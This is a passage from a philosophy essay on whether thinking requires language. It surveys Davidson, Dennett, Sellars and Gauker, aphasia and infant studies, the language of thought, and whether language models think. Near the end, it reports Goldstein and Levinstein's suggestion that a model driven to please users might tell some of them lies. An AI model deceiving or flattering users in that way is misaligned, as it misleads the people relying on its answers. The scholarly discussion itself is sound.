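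He also discussed a dog that chases a squirrel and then barks up the wrong tree. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the squirrel is there. But if we say that a dog knows its master is home, and the master is president of a bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we had no real idea how to answer. As Diana Couto notes, his claims have led many to place him in the tradition of Descartes, in which creatures without language are mindless machines. Davidson admitted that puzzles like the one about the bank president don't amount to an argument, however, and he ended the essay with a proper one:

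1. Nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken.
2. To understand this, one must grasp the difference between true and false beliefs, and so have the concept of belief.
3. People can get that concept only by interpreting speech.
4. So only interpreters of speech have beliefs.
5. All other thoughts depend on beliefs, so only interpreters of speech think.

Step 3 relies on Davidson's account of interpretation. Suppose a visitor who is learning German hears a man say "Es regnet" on a dry day. She may have misunderstood the words, or he may be wrong about the weather. She can't work out what he means without assuming something about what he believes. Davidson advises her to assume that the man is right about most things, but to allow for a mistake where doing so makes better sense of him overall. She therefore needs to distinguish what the man takes to be true from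 what is true.

That seems a good account of one use for the concept of belief, but it doesn't show that there are no others. A girl who watches her brother look for his shoes in the wrong cupboard might get the idea of a mistake without hearing him say anything. Step 1 is weaker still. The dog is wrong about the squirrel, but changes direction when the squirrel runs out from behind another tree. It can make and correct a mistake, and it isn't clear why it must also understand that it made one.

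If Davidson is right about interpretation, the Ryleans need a concept of belief to understand one another, and Sellars gave them too few concepts to do so. But Jones discovered inner episodes, and the Ryleans could have a concept of belief without suspecting that such episodes exist. A Rylean could say that her neighbour wrongly takes the berries to be safe, and treat this as a fact about what the neighbour is ready to say and do. Davidson would reject that as a definition of belief, but the Ryleans could use the concept without defining it.

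### Predicting a clam

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, requires much less of a believer. He begins with how we predict what things do. We could predict when an alarm clock will ring by studying its physics, but it is easier to assume that it will work as designed. With people we usually take what he calls the intentional stance. We assume that a person is rational, and work out what she ought to want and, given what she has seen and heard, what she ought to believe. Then we predict that she will do whatever she believes will get her what she wants.

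Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He says the strategy works on clams, since we can predict that once a clam believes there is danger about, it will keep its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. The strategy even works on a thermostat, though there is little to predict.

Dennett thinks the intentional stance reveals something real and is more than a way of talking. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. An Earthling hears a woman on the telephone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and predicts that a car carrying two people will soon pull up outside. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but he would find the Earthling's success miraculous. Dennett concludes, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's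 *The intentional stance*, that there are "patterns in human affairs that impose themselves", whatever small physical disturbances occur.

Dennett warns against taking speech as the model for belief. A diner can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but it is hard to see how a creature without language could want anything so specific. Putting a desire into words can also require more precision than we had in mind, as if a waiter asked someone ordering baked beans how many they wanted. Dennett infers that beliefs and desires that match a sentence are special cases, and may be a poor guide to the rest. This supports Marras's objection that speech doesn't fit all thought. Dennett also argued elsewhere that thoughts have no more basic kind of aboutness from which words could get their meaning.

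From the intentional stance, we would say that the woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. We would make the same prediction whether or not she had any thought about rain at ten past eight. Dennett's theory may be right about belief, but Jones's theory was about thoughts that occur at particular times.

### A pupil's verdict on Davidson and Sellars

In 2025, Gauker compared Davidson's and Sellars's theories of meaning and found that each had something the other lacked. He had taken classes with Davidson in Chicago and with Sellars in Pittsburgh, and as far as he knows, nobody else did both.

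Gauker objects that Davidson begs the question. Davidson explains how we understand other people's words by matching them with thoughts of our own, but has no comparable theory of what gives those thoughts their content. Davidson also held that people who communicate needn't share a language. Gauker compares this to a ship on which every pirate speaks his own language and has a theory of everyone else's. He thinks Davidson ignores how the meaning of a word depends on a whole community.

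Sellars doesn't beg the question, because he explains both thoughts and words by rules of use. But Gauker doubts that anyone can find enough of these rules. We may infer "it's an animal" from "it's a dog", but also from "it's a cat". And if something is friendly and furry and yelps, we can't safely infer that it's a dog, since it may be a fox. Gauker thinks Davidson's theory has the advantage of not needing such rules.

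Even a complete set of rules for a language might be useless. Gauker imagines a language with good rules for when to say "That's a dog", "That's a horse" and "That's a pig", but the only thing anyone may infer from any of these sentences is "How very nice!" Brandom could answer that these words would be little more than labels. That explains what is wrong with the imaginary language, but a list of rules still doesn't explain what makes real languages useful, which is Gauker's question.

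Gauker also thinks that Jones modelled thought on the wrong kind of speech. Sellars used to ask his students to picture him arriving at a mailbox, striking his forehead and saying to nobody, "I forgot to bring the letters!" According to Gauker, saying this achieves nothing, whereas telling a hungry companion that something is edible achieves something. Gauker would model thought on conversation instead. When a tourist asks him the way to a church, he gives directions without considering anyone's intentions, and people can ask themselves questions and answer them in the same way.

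This is a useful amendment. One step of silent thinking often leads to the next as a question leads to its answer, and Ryle found this hard to explain. But the criticism of Sellars seems too strong. His model needs the remark at the mailbox to be connected with going home for the letters, and the two can be connected even if saying the remark aloud is pointless.

Gauker accepts that some other kind of thinking must lie behind speech, and suggests people do it in images. When he reassembles a tap, he pictures two parts fitting together before he tries them, much as the man with the sofa may have done. But picturing a dog isn't classifying anything as a dog, so a creature without language can solve problems in images but can't think in concepts. The images don't give words their meaning either, because a speaker can't expect her listener to form the same ones. Gauker thinks we talk about meaning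 mainly to regulate how people use words, as when we explain "dissembling" to someone who doesn't know the word.

| | Does speech have its meaning without inner thoughts? | Can a creature without language think? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | No, but people can understand it before they have the concept of a thought | Yes, though not consciously |
| Brandom | Yes, from a practice of giving and asking for reasons | No, it can only feel and respond |
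| Davidson | No, and neither explains the other | No |
| Dennett | Yes, in that thoughts have no more basic meaning to lend it | Yes, even a clam has beliefs |
| Gauker | Yes, though speaking requires thinking in images | Only in images, without concepts |

Some of the disagreement about animals is over what should count as a thought. If a crow bent a wire to reach some food, Dennett would credit it with a belief about the wire, and Gauker could say it had pictured the hook. Brandom could grant everything the crow did and still deny that it had a concept, because nobody can ask it for its reasons. Experiments won't change his mind, but they can test whether people need words for tasks such as arithmetic or working out what someone else believes. On Davidson's view, a person who had never been able to interpret speech should be unable to do either.

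## Evidence on thought without language, 1990s to 2026

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, usually a stroke. People with severe aphasia may be unable to build a sentence or follow one, so studying them can help test whether thinking requires speech. If verbal behaviourism is literally true, someone who can no longer form a sentence is never about to say it, and so can't have the thought it expresses. Davidson's view is harder to test this way, because people with aphasia could interpret speech before they fell ill.

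### Arithmetic without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R. All three still understood many single words but had largely lost grammar. When they heard or read "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and a picture of the lion killing the man, they did no better than chance.

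Arithmetic depends on structure too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers. The men solved 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 such subtractions, half of which had negative answers. They also coped with brackets. In 64 problems like 36 ÷ (3 × 2), they made only four, one and two mistakes from working left to right, which in this example would give 24 instead of 6. In another task S.O., a former university professor, had to keep writing larger numbers that were still below 3. He wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, changed the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding digits.

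He can't have been relying much on number words. When he had to label a quantity, he wrote the right word 14 per cent of the time and the right digit every time.

A man with brain damage who can't tell whether "The man killed the lion" fits a picture has lost more than the ability to speak. Curare, by contrast, blocks speech but leaves both understanding and the readiness to speak intact. A verbal behaviourist might say that the brain damage also leaves this readiness intact, but it is hard to believe that the man is ready to say something with the same structure as that sentence.

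A better reply is that the men used digits and could write down intermediate steps. Digits are public symbols, and teachers correct children who misuse them much as parents correct their speech. So the study shows that adults can do arithmetic without the grammar of a spoken language, but not that they could do it without any symbols learned from other people. This fits the suggestion that Jones should model thoughts on everything people do openly with symbols, not only on speech.

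S.A. was 57 when Varley and colleagues published their results. At 78 he took part in another study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), along with G.S., a man of 50. In one task, they had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another and apply it to new lists. For example, [5, 7] became [7, 5, 7], and [6, 8] became [8, 6, 8]. G.S. found 39 rules out of 40 and S.A. found 19 out of 25, about as good as the 40 healthy people who took the test. On a test of completing patterns of shapes, both men scored well above average for their ages.

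These results count against verbal behaviourism as a literal theory, because G.S. found rules that he seems to have had no way of putting into words. They don't count against theoretical mentalism. We might explain what he wrote by saying that he thought the last number had to be repeated at the front. We can use that sentence to describe what went on in him even though he might not have understood it.

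### What the language areas respond to

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, combine such cases with evidence from functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that indicate where the brain is active. Researchers first find a person's language areas by comparing her brain's responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words. They then check whether those areas become active during other tasks. Fedorenko and her colleagues report that these language areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, logical reasoning, reading computer code and thinking about what other people believe.

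Logic puzzles usually come in sentences, so the language areas have to be active while people read them. Kean and colleagues therefore compared easy and hard arguments that use almost the same words. Both kinds may begin "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." The easy one continues "The block is large. So, the block is not yellow", and the hard one "The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." The 23 people who did this task found the hard arguments more difficult, and some brain areas were more active during them, but the language areas were not. The natural explanation is that people use the language areas to understand the sentences and then use other areas to work out what follows from them.

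Seventeen people attempted the number lists in the scanner. Their language areas did respond slightly more when they were looking for a rule than when they were applying one, but the difference was less than a quarter of the difference between sentences and nonsense words. In a separate imaging study, *Intuitive physical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues concluded that people don't use language to reason about physical objects either. This supports Marras's objection, since the man who got the sofa through the door was reasoning about a physical object.

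The result about logic is awkward for the verbal behaviourist, who treats inferring as moving from one sentence to another. If inferring were only that, we might expect the brain areas that process sentences to be more active when the inference is harder. Sellars himself could accept the result more easily, because he left it to scientists to find out what thoughts are made of.

Brain scans can understate or overstate the role of language in thought. Functional MRI is slow, and Kean and colleagues concede that it might miss a brief contribution from the language areas. Activity in an area also doesn't show that the area is necessary. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas respond when people judge pictured events, but concludes from tests of S.A. and P.R. that people can make these judgments without them. The case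 that thought doesn't require language therefore depends heavily on a few patients, and S.A. is one of them in all three studies.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages are well adapted to communication. Common words tend to be short, and speakers tend to put words that belong together near each other. Chomsky took the ambiguity of language as a sign that it isn't mainly for communicating. They reply that ambiguity saves effort when the listener can rely on context, and that it would be odd in a medium for thinking, because our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us.

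In the rejoinder *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Fedorenko and her co-authors have the better evidence, but it bears only indirectly on Sellars. People may think in a language that listeners' needs have shaped. When a woman alone at her window says "It will rain", we can't tell from the convenient shortness of the word "rain" whether she is thinking or expressing a thought she already had.

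### Are these the right patients?

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* objects that people like S.A. have lost their grammar but kept what it calls core language. S.A. could match a spoken word to the right picture 60 times out of 66. Rarer patients, who have lost their grammar but also fail at this task and can't produce any meaningful language, do worse at reasoning. The paper suggests that patients who have lost only grammar reason well because they can still talk to themselves silently.

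*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review, describes two earlier studies by Baldo and colleagues that suggest the same conclusion. In one, stroke patients who were worse at naming and comprehension were also worse at sorting cards by colour, shape or number. In the other, patients with aphasia had more trouble with visual puzzles that required working out relations than with those they could solve by matching patterns.

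Kean and colleagues answer that the language areas lie close to areas used in reasoning, so a large stroke will often damage both. Patients will therefore tend to lose both abilities, even if neither depends on the other. So one man who reasons well without language can be stronger evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than many people who do both badly.

That is right only if the man has lost the language that matters. Two other papers examine how much inner speech people with aphasia have, and their findings seem to differ. In *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a pilot study, most participants said they used inner speech often. But *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* reports that people with several types of aphasia had great difficulty judging silently whether words rhyme. These findings could both be true, since someone may often hear words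 in her head without being able to do much with them.

Even if S.A. was silently using words, they would not explain all of his results. The words "fifty-nine", "thirteen" and "minus" don't distinguish 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 unless he could also order them and understand what the order meant, and he had largely lost that ability in language. His remaining words might have helped him with other tasks, so the objection is a good reason not to generalise from arithmetic to all thought.

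Reasoning about other people's beliefs is a harder case. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* tested 14 people with a brain disease that was gradually damaging their language. They watched wordless videos about a character with a false belief, then judged whether the ending was appropriate. They did worse than healthy people, and their ability to repeat sentences predicted their scores better than their memory and attention did. Davidson would have expected a link between grammar and understanding that someone is mistaken. But a progressive disease, like a stroke, can damage neighbouring brain areas, and Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who still understand what someone else believes. Those cases suggest that adults don't need grammar to reason about others' beliefs, although it may help.

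### People who have not learned to talk

All these patients had used language for decades before their aphasia. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics, even if adults can later do it without them. Evidence from aphasia therefore can't refute the view that children become able to think by learning to talk, which Sellars's theory allows.

Deaf children whose parents can hear and don't know a sign language offer a better test, because they may grow up for years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms them and that some kinds of reasoning develop late. Still, they can learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes. This counts against Davidson's view that only people who can interpret speech have thoughts. He could answer that these children and their parents usually communicate by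 gesture, and that understanding a gesture is a kind of interpretation. But then his argument may no longer rule out thought in a dog that responds to pointing.

Infants have had less time to learn from other people. In 2018 Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed short films to children of 12 and 19 months. Two objects, for instance a snake and a ball, went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them without revealing which. When the snake appeared from behind the screen, a viewer could work out that the ball was in the cup. The infants looked longer if the cup was then shown to hold the wrong object. Their pupils also widened when they could have drawn the conclusion, and adults showed similar signs. *Seeing inferences*, which adapted the films for a study of adults, takes these signs to suggest that the reasoning doesn't depend directly on language.

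The experiment shows that the infants expected the ball, but how they came to expect it is less clear. They may have had inner symbols for "or" and "not", or they may simply have kept track of two objects and, on seeing one, expected the other in the cup. Sellars could call the second process a primitive inference of the kind he attributed to dogs that smell smoke. So the study is evidence against the view that only speakers can think, which Sellars had given up by 1981, but it doesn't show that infants reason in the way he thought only language users could.

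Older children don't always pass. Kean and colleagues mention studies in which children as old as two and a half failed simple problems of this type. The children may have needed more language first, or they may have had trouble keeping several possibilities in mind. In *A Continuity in Logical Development* (Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda, 2024), 36 children aged 2.3 to 3.2 did better. They ruled out alternatives to learn a new word, to learn a fact about a person and to find out who had won a race. They could already talk, so this is weak evidence about thought without speech, but few of them can have had much practice with words such as "or".

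All these problems involve only "or" and "not". *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* points out that this is the most basic kind of logic, and that it is not yet known when children begin to reason with words like "all" and "some". None of the infant studies tests for the kind of general belief Sellars thought dogs lack.

### A parrot, crows and the word "same"

The same paper lists great apes, baboons and grey parrots among the animals that have shown some ability to reason by elimination. A simple test is to hide a nut in one of two cups and show the animal that one is empty. But an animal can find the nut just by avoiding the empty cup.

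Irene Pepperberg and colleagues gave a harder version to a grey parrot called Griffin in 2019. They hid one nut in each of two pairs of cups, then showed him that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair was then certain to hold a nut, while each cup in the other pair had only an even chance. A bird that merely avoided the empty cup would choose the certain one a third of the time. Griffin chose it far more often. He had learned to label objects in English, so he wasn't entirely without words, but nobody had taught him to say "if it isn't in this one, it must be in that one".

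Nelson looks for a test that Sellars's followers would have to accept. Clark's nutcrackers and magpies can learn to distinguish pairs of identical pictures from pairs of different ones, and then do so with pictures they have never seen. Nelson grants that birds might manage some tasks of this sort just by mapping what is in front of them. In a harder test, relational matching-to-sample, the animal sees a card with, say, two identical squares, and must then choose a card with two identical circles over a card with a circle and a star. Neither choice contains a square, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same shape again. Nelson concludes that an animal that passes, as crows and amazon parrots have, must be aware of sameness itself.

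The birds may notice sameness, or they may notice only the amount of visual variety on a card, which is lower when the shapes match. Nelson would need a further argument to show that responding to variety isn't enough. Even so, the result undermines the claim that animals can respond only to particular objects and their visible features.

Brandom objected that the parrot that squawks "That's red" draws no inferences. Nelson replies that drawing inferences sounds like a testable ability. A follower of Brandom may say that inference involves norms that no experiment can detect. But then, Nelson argues, there could be creatures that behave exactly as we do yet have no norms, and we could never tell whether our neighbours were among them.

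Nelson also considers whether an animal could meet Sellars's condition that knowers must know how reliable they are. Nelson thinks an implicit grasp of the difference between how things are and how they look would be enough, and cites experiments suggesting that chimpanzees have it. This condition is weaker than the one Sellars stated, since a chimpanzee that isn't fooled by appearances may still have no view about its own reliability.

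### What words might add

Even if some thinking comes before language, language may make other thinking possible. Fedorenko and colleagues describe experiments in which young children solved problems about relative size more easily after an adult called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". In others, teaching children or apes a word or symbol for "same" helped them with problems about sameness. Researchers have also linked the lack of number words in some Amazonian cultures to difficulty with exact quantities.

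The word "nine" might become part of a child's thinking, so that she can think something she couldn't think before, or it might only direct her attention and help her remember. Fedorenko and colleagues favour a modest role for words, partly because language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. They add that the digit 9 can serve the same purpose as the word. This counts against the idea that only spoken language will do, but it leaves open whether a child could have got as far without either the word or the digit.

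### People with little inner speech

Surveys of inner experience suggest that it isn't unusual to think without words running through one's head. In *The phenomena of inner experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) asked 30 students to describe ten randomly chosen moments each. They counted inner speech, mental pictures, feelings, sensations and what they call unsymbolized thinking, in which a person thinks something definite without noticing any words or images. Each occurred in roughly a quarter of the moments or more, and some moments included more than one.

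These are averages, and people differ a great deal. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their inner experience, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. After reading a list of five unrelated words, those with more inner speech recalled an average of 4.19 in the right order, against 3.69 for the others. They were also better at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed.

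But they were no better at switching between adding and subtracting, and category names such as "cat" and "dog" affected both groups' judgments about pictures similarly. Earlier studies had linked both abilities to language. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants had substituted finger taps for an inner voice, using the index finger for one type of task and the middle finger for the other.

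Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. A commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, objects that they compared people with more and less inner speech, and had no compelling evidence that anyone lacks it entirely. The objection seems fair, since a low score on a questionnaire isn't zero, and people may not notice everything that goes on in their heads.

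These findings are a problem for the view that thinking is an inner voice. They matter less to verbal behaviourism, because being ready to say something doesn't require hearing it in one's head first. Someone with no inner voice may answer "yes, it looks like rain" as promptly as anyone else. Sellars also denied that thinking consists in verbal imagery, so Jones's theory doesn't predict that people will hear their thoughts.

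### The return of the language of thought

Even if people don't think in the language they speak, they might think in another one, as Fodor argued in 1975. In 2023 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum made a different case for such a language, based on experiments across cognitive science. They listed six features that should occur together if it exists. It would have separate parts, as a sentence has words. The same part could fill different roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". It would also have predicates that apply to things, operators such as "not" and "or", abstract contents, and a form that lets one thought lead to many others. They found signs of these features in adults' perception and automatic judgments, and in studies of infants and animals, including experiments on reasoning by elimination.

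This is the strongest evidence for an inner medium that resembles speech in structure, but each feature alone is weak evidence. Sellars's Jumblese applies predicates to things without a separate sign for each predicate. An infant might expect the ball without a symbol for "or". The argument therefore depends on whether the features occur together, but an experiment on infants or parrots usually tests only one or two of them.

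In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) accepts some kind of language of thought but rejects Fodor's comparison with a digital computer. Piccinini argues that neurons don't encode information digitally, and that how they process it depends on much more than the structure of the symbols. Fodor's defenders often say that very different machines can run the same program, so facts about neurons show only how the brain carries out a computation. Piccinini answers that a machine can follow a set of steps only if its components can carry them out, and that we learn from neuroscience what components the brain has.

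In his view, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that humans have some neural representations that share part of the structure of natural language, and that these both support speech and benefit from it. He also credits Sellars's 1956 essay with turning the language of thought from something philosophers found by introspection into a model that might explain behaviour, which is the part of theoretical mentalism that Jones contributed.

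Piccinini's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the study of S.A. and G.S., whose reasoning survived although their grammar didn't. If the only language-like thoughts are those closely tied to natural language, the two men were probably using something else. The full title of Kean and colleagues' paper states that "the language of thought is not natural language", but their results support only the denial that people think in natural language, and don't establish that people think in some other language. Kean and colleagues admit that people might reason with something like diagrams, or with remembered patterns of events, though they find a system of symbols more promising. If G.S. solved his puzzles with something like diagrams, Fodor would be wrong about those puzzles. Jones could keep his theory, but he would need to explain how diagrams could express what "if" and "not" express.

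## Does fluent speech show that a language model thinks? 1950 to 2026

S.A. and G.S. could reason although they had lost most of their grammar. Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by contrast, produce fluent text, but philosophers disagree about whether they think.

The idea that conversation reveals a mind is older than computers. Descartes wrote in 1637 that someone might build a machine that utters words, but no machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said". Daniel Rothschild quotes the passage in *Language and Thought* (2025), a different work from Davies's paper of the same title. He notes that the mathematician Alan Turing later treated the same ability as a mark of reason.

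### Judging by conversation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether machines can think. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the word "think", he wrote, we would have to look for it in something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. So he replaced the question with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

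A verbal behaviourist identifies thinking with candid remarks that serve no purpose. The machine's remarks serve to make it pass for a person, so they are not quite the kind of speech that interests him. If it types "I have brown hair", for example, it isn't thinking out loud.

Ned Block treated the Turing test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, and tried to refute it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he first improved the definition, because human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge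 from the definition, and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" over "disposition" so that paralysed people would qualify.

His argument against the improved definition goes like this:

1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly.
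3. A large team with enough time could in principle list all of those.
4. A machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next sentence in it. After the reply, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
5. This machine could respond sensibly to anything anyone typed.
6. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.
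7. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its responses.

Block started from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, so the list would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because one conceivable exception refutes a definition. He added that if matter is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head. The programmers would also have to know the maximum length of the conversation in advance, but people can't talk for ever either.

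Step 6 seems right. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. He may play brilliant games without being any good at chess. Still, the argument refutes only a definition. Since nobody could build the machine in practice, an hour of sensible conversation remains good evidence that a system does something other than look up replies.

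Block's target was Turing, but his machine is also a harder case for verbal behaviourism than the parrot or the actor, because its programmers chose its remarks to fit together. Block also imagined a robot with stored responses to everything it might see or hear, so we can't dismiss the case by saying that the machine never perceives or acts. Taken literally, verbal behaviourism seems to imply that this robot thinks it will rain whenever it is about to print "it will rain". Jones can deny this, because he posits inner episodes that lead to one another as remarks do, and the robot has only a list of stored responses.

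### Why a trained model is not a lookup table

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model adjusts these lists to reflect the tokens that came before, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and slightly changes the model's weights, the stored numbers used in all these calculations. Later, people or other models rate its answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.

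A language model's weights can't be a list of conversations like Block's. Developers train models on roughly 10¹³ tokens, while by Block's calculation the list would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Rothschild adds that copying would be enough to produce a suitable reply only if that reply and the user's words had appeared together in the training text, and usually they haven't.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), cite two experiments on small networks. One network learned from transcripts of the board game Othello. The researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the network later did just as well on those games as on the others. Another network learned addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after ten is three. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly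 on new ones. After about ten thousand rounds of training it had learned a general method, equivalent to moving round a circle, and it then lost the memorised answers.

But a system can use something between a list of answers and a general method. Other researchers found that the Othello network relied partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb. Block accepted that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, but he couldn't say how much of this it would need. So his argument doesn't count against trained models, though it doesn't show that they think.

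Philosophers disagree about what to examine when considering whether a language model thinks: the text it produces, that text together with what the system does, or what happens inside it.

### Arguing from the text

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Rothschild also relies on the text that models produce, but draws a weaker conclusion. He counts a system as reasoning if it produces reasonable inferences, and sets aside whether it has mental states.

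Rothschild's examples are from an earlier generation of language models. In August 2024 he asked one what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move down the slope and might fall off the edge, which is sensible if the roll is lying on its side. In 2025 he claimed that only systems with extensive training on language could reason well across many subjects, such as physics, numbers and people's motives. Programs that learned video games without language needed hundreds of hours of practice at each one. He also described language models as weak at careful logic and mathematics, but later models are good at both.

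His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The sentence "Your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about two hundred bits on a computer, while a fifteen-second video of the theft takes up about twelve million. A system that predicts the next frame of the video faces far more possibilities than one that predicts the next word, and most of the differences between those possibilities are irrelevant.

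Rothschild infers that learning a language, and a great deal of information expressed in it, could also have transformed human minds, though he calls this only a possibility. Models learn from far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime, and children know something about objects and other people before they can talk. The proposal is compatible with the evidence from aphasia if it is read as a claim about how people become able to think.

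Rothschild also thinks that models are evidence against Fodor, since they learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought. Models do weaken Fodor's claim that all learning is hypothesis testing, as the connectionist networks of the 1980s did. But Fodor was explaining how a child learns what "dog" means, and he could deny that a model has learned this. We can't answer him without knowing whether a model's words mean anything, and Rothschild leaves that question open.

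### Adding action

Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that text alone is enough for belief and desire. Dennett and Davidson treat beliefs and desires as a set that explains what someone does, and a chatbot might seem to only produce sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that we would credit a person with beliefs even if she could act only by typing. They also point to coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents divide a job into parts, write the code, test it, and try something else if the test fails.

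Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for hesitating to say that such an agent believes there is a mistake in a file and wants to remove it, though that description is natural. The user sets the agent's goal, and the agents they describe start each session without any memory of the last. Their behaviour may also reflect a mixture of influences from training and instructions rather than a single set of desires. And a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does.

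The point about goals seems weak, since employees also pursue goals that someone else has set. The instability is a more serious objection. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. In the second case, some of the answers would be lies. They conclude that the question is open.

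Coding agents have much of what Sellars thought a language needs, though Goldstein and Levinstein don't discuss him. An agent reports the result of a test, draws a conclusion from the report, and changes the file because of that conclusion. An agent that writes "I will now run the tests" and runs them resembles the woman who says "I'll take the umbrella" and takes it. A program that can only continue text lacks these connections with perception and action. But anyone who judges purely by behaviour will have to credit Block's robot with beliefs as well.

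### Looking for representations

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models represent the world. They take five conditions from different theories of representation. A system's internal states should carry information about things outside it, affect what it does, and lead to one another roughly as ordinary reasoning would. The relations between these states should mirror relations between the things they stand for, as on a map. And a process like natural selection should have given the states this role. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, mostly from experiments that read or alter internal states, that models meet all five conditions.

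One of their examples relies on behaviour. In 2022 researchers gave GPT-3, an early model trained only on text, the names of some reddish colours along with the numbers that screens use to mix them. The model could then match names and numbers for blues. Apparently it had already learned from text how the colours are related to one another.

The conditions about maps and selection are close to Sellars's account of animals. For Sellars, though, an inner symbol stands for a bone because it guides a strategy for finding the bone. Training selects a model's states for predicting the next token, so they might stand only for words. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that keeping track of the world can be a means to predicting words, as it would be for anyone trying to continue a physics textbook. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us which states are about physics and which are about textbooks.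 Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that representation may come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some extent.

### Do the words mean anything?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that models have none.

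Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with an example using the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will think she has said something true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that it was false, because she meant the animal. They extend the point to all words, since any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that the speaker's thought explains why she says what she does.

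Some of their reasons for denying that models have such intentions are stronger than others. They say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the list of numbers the model starts with, which later layers change to fit the context. They also point out that models learn only to predict tokens. To show why this matters, they imagine a community whose sentences have the same grammar as ours and follow one another in the same way, but mean very different things. Training on that community's texts would produce the same model, so the patterns in a text can't by themselves determine what it means.

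This conclusion seems correct, but something other than the patterns might determine what a model's words refer to, as the liquid in the rivers determines what "water" refers to on Putnam's Twin Earth. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words refer to things because the words come from a community that uses them to refer to those things. A student who has read only the false claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic can still use his name to talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that she must intend to use the name as others do. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would no longer be using it to refer to the mathematician.

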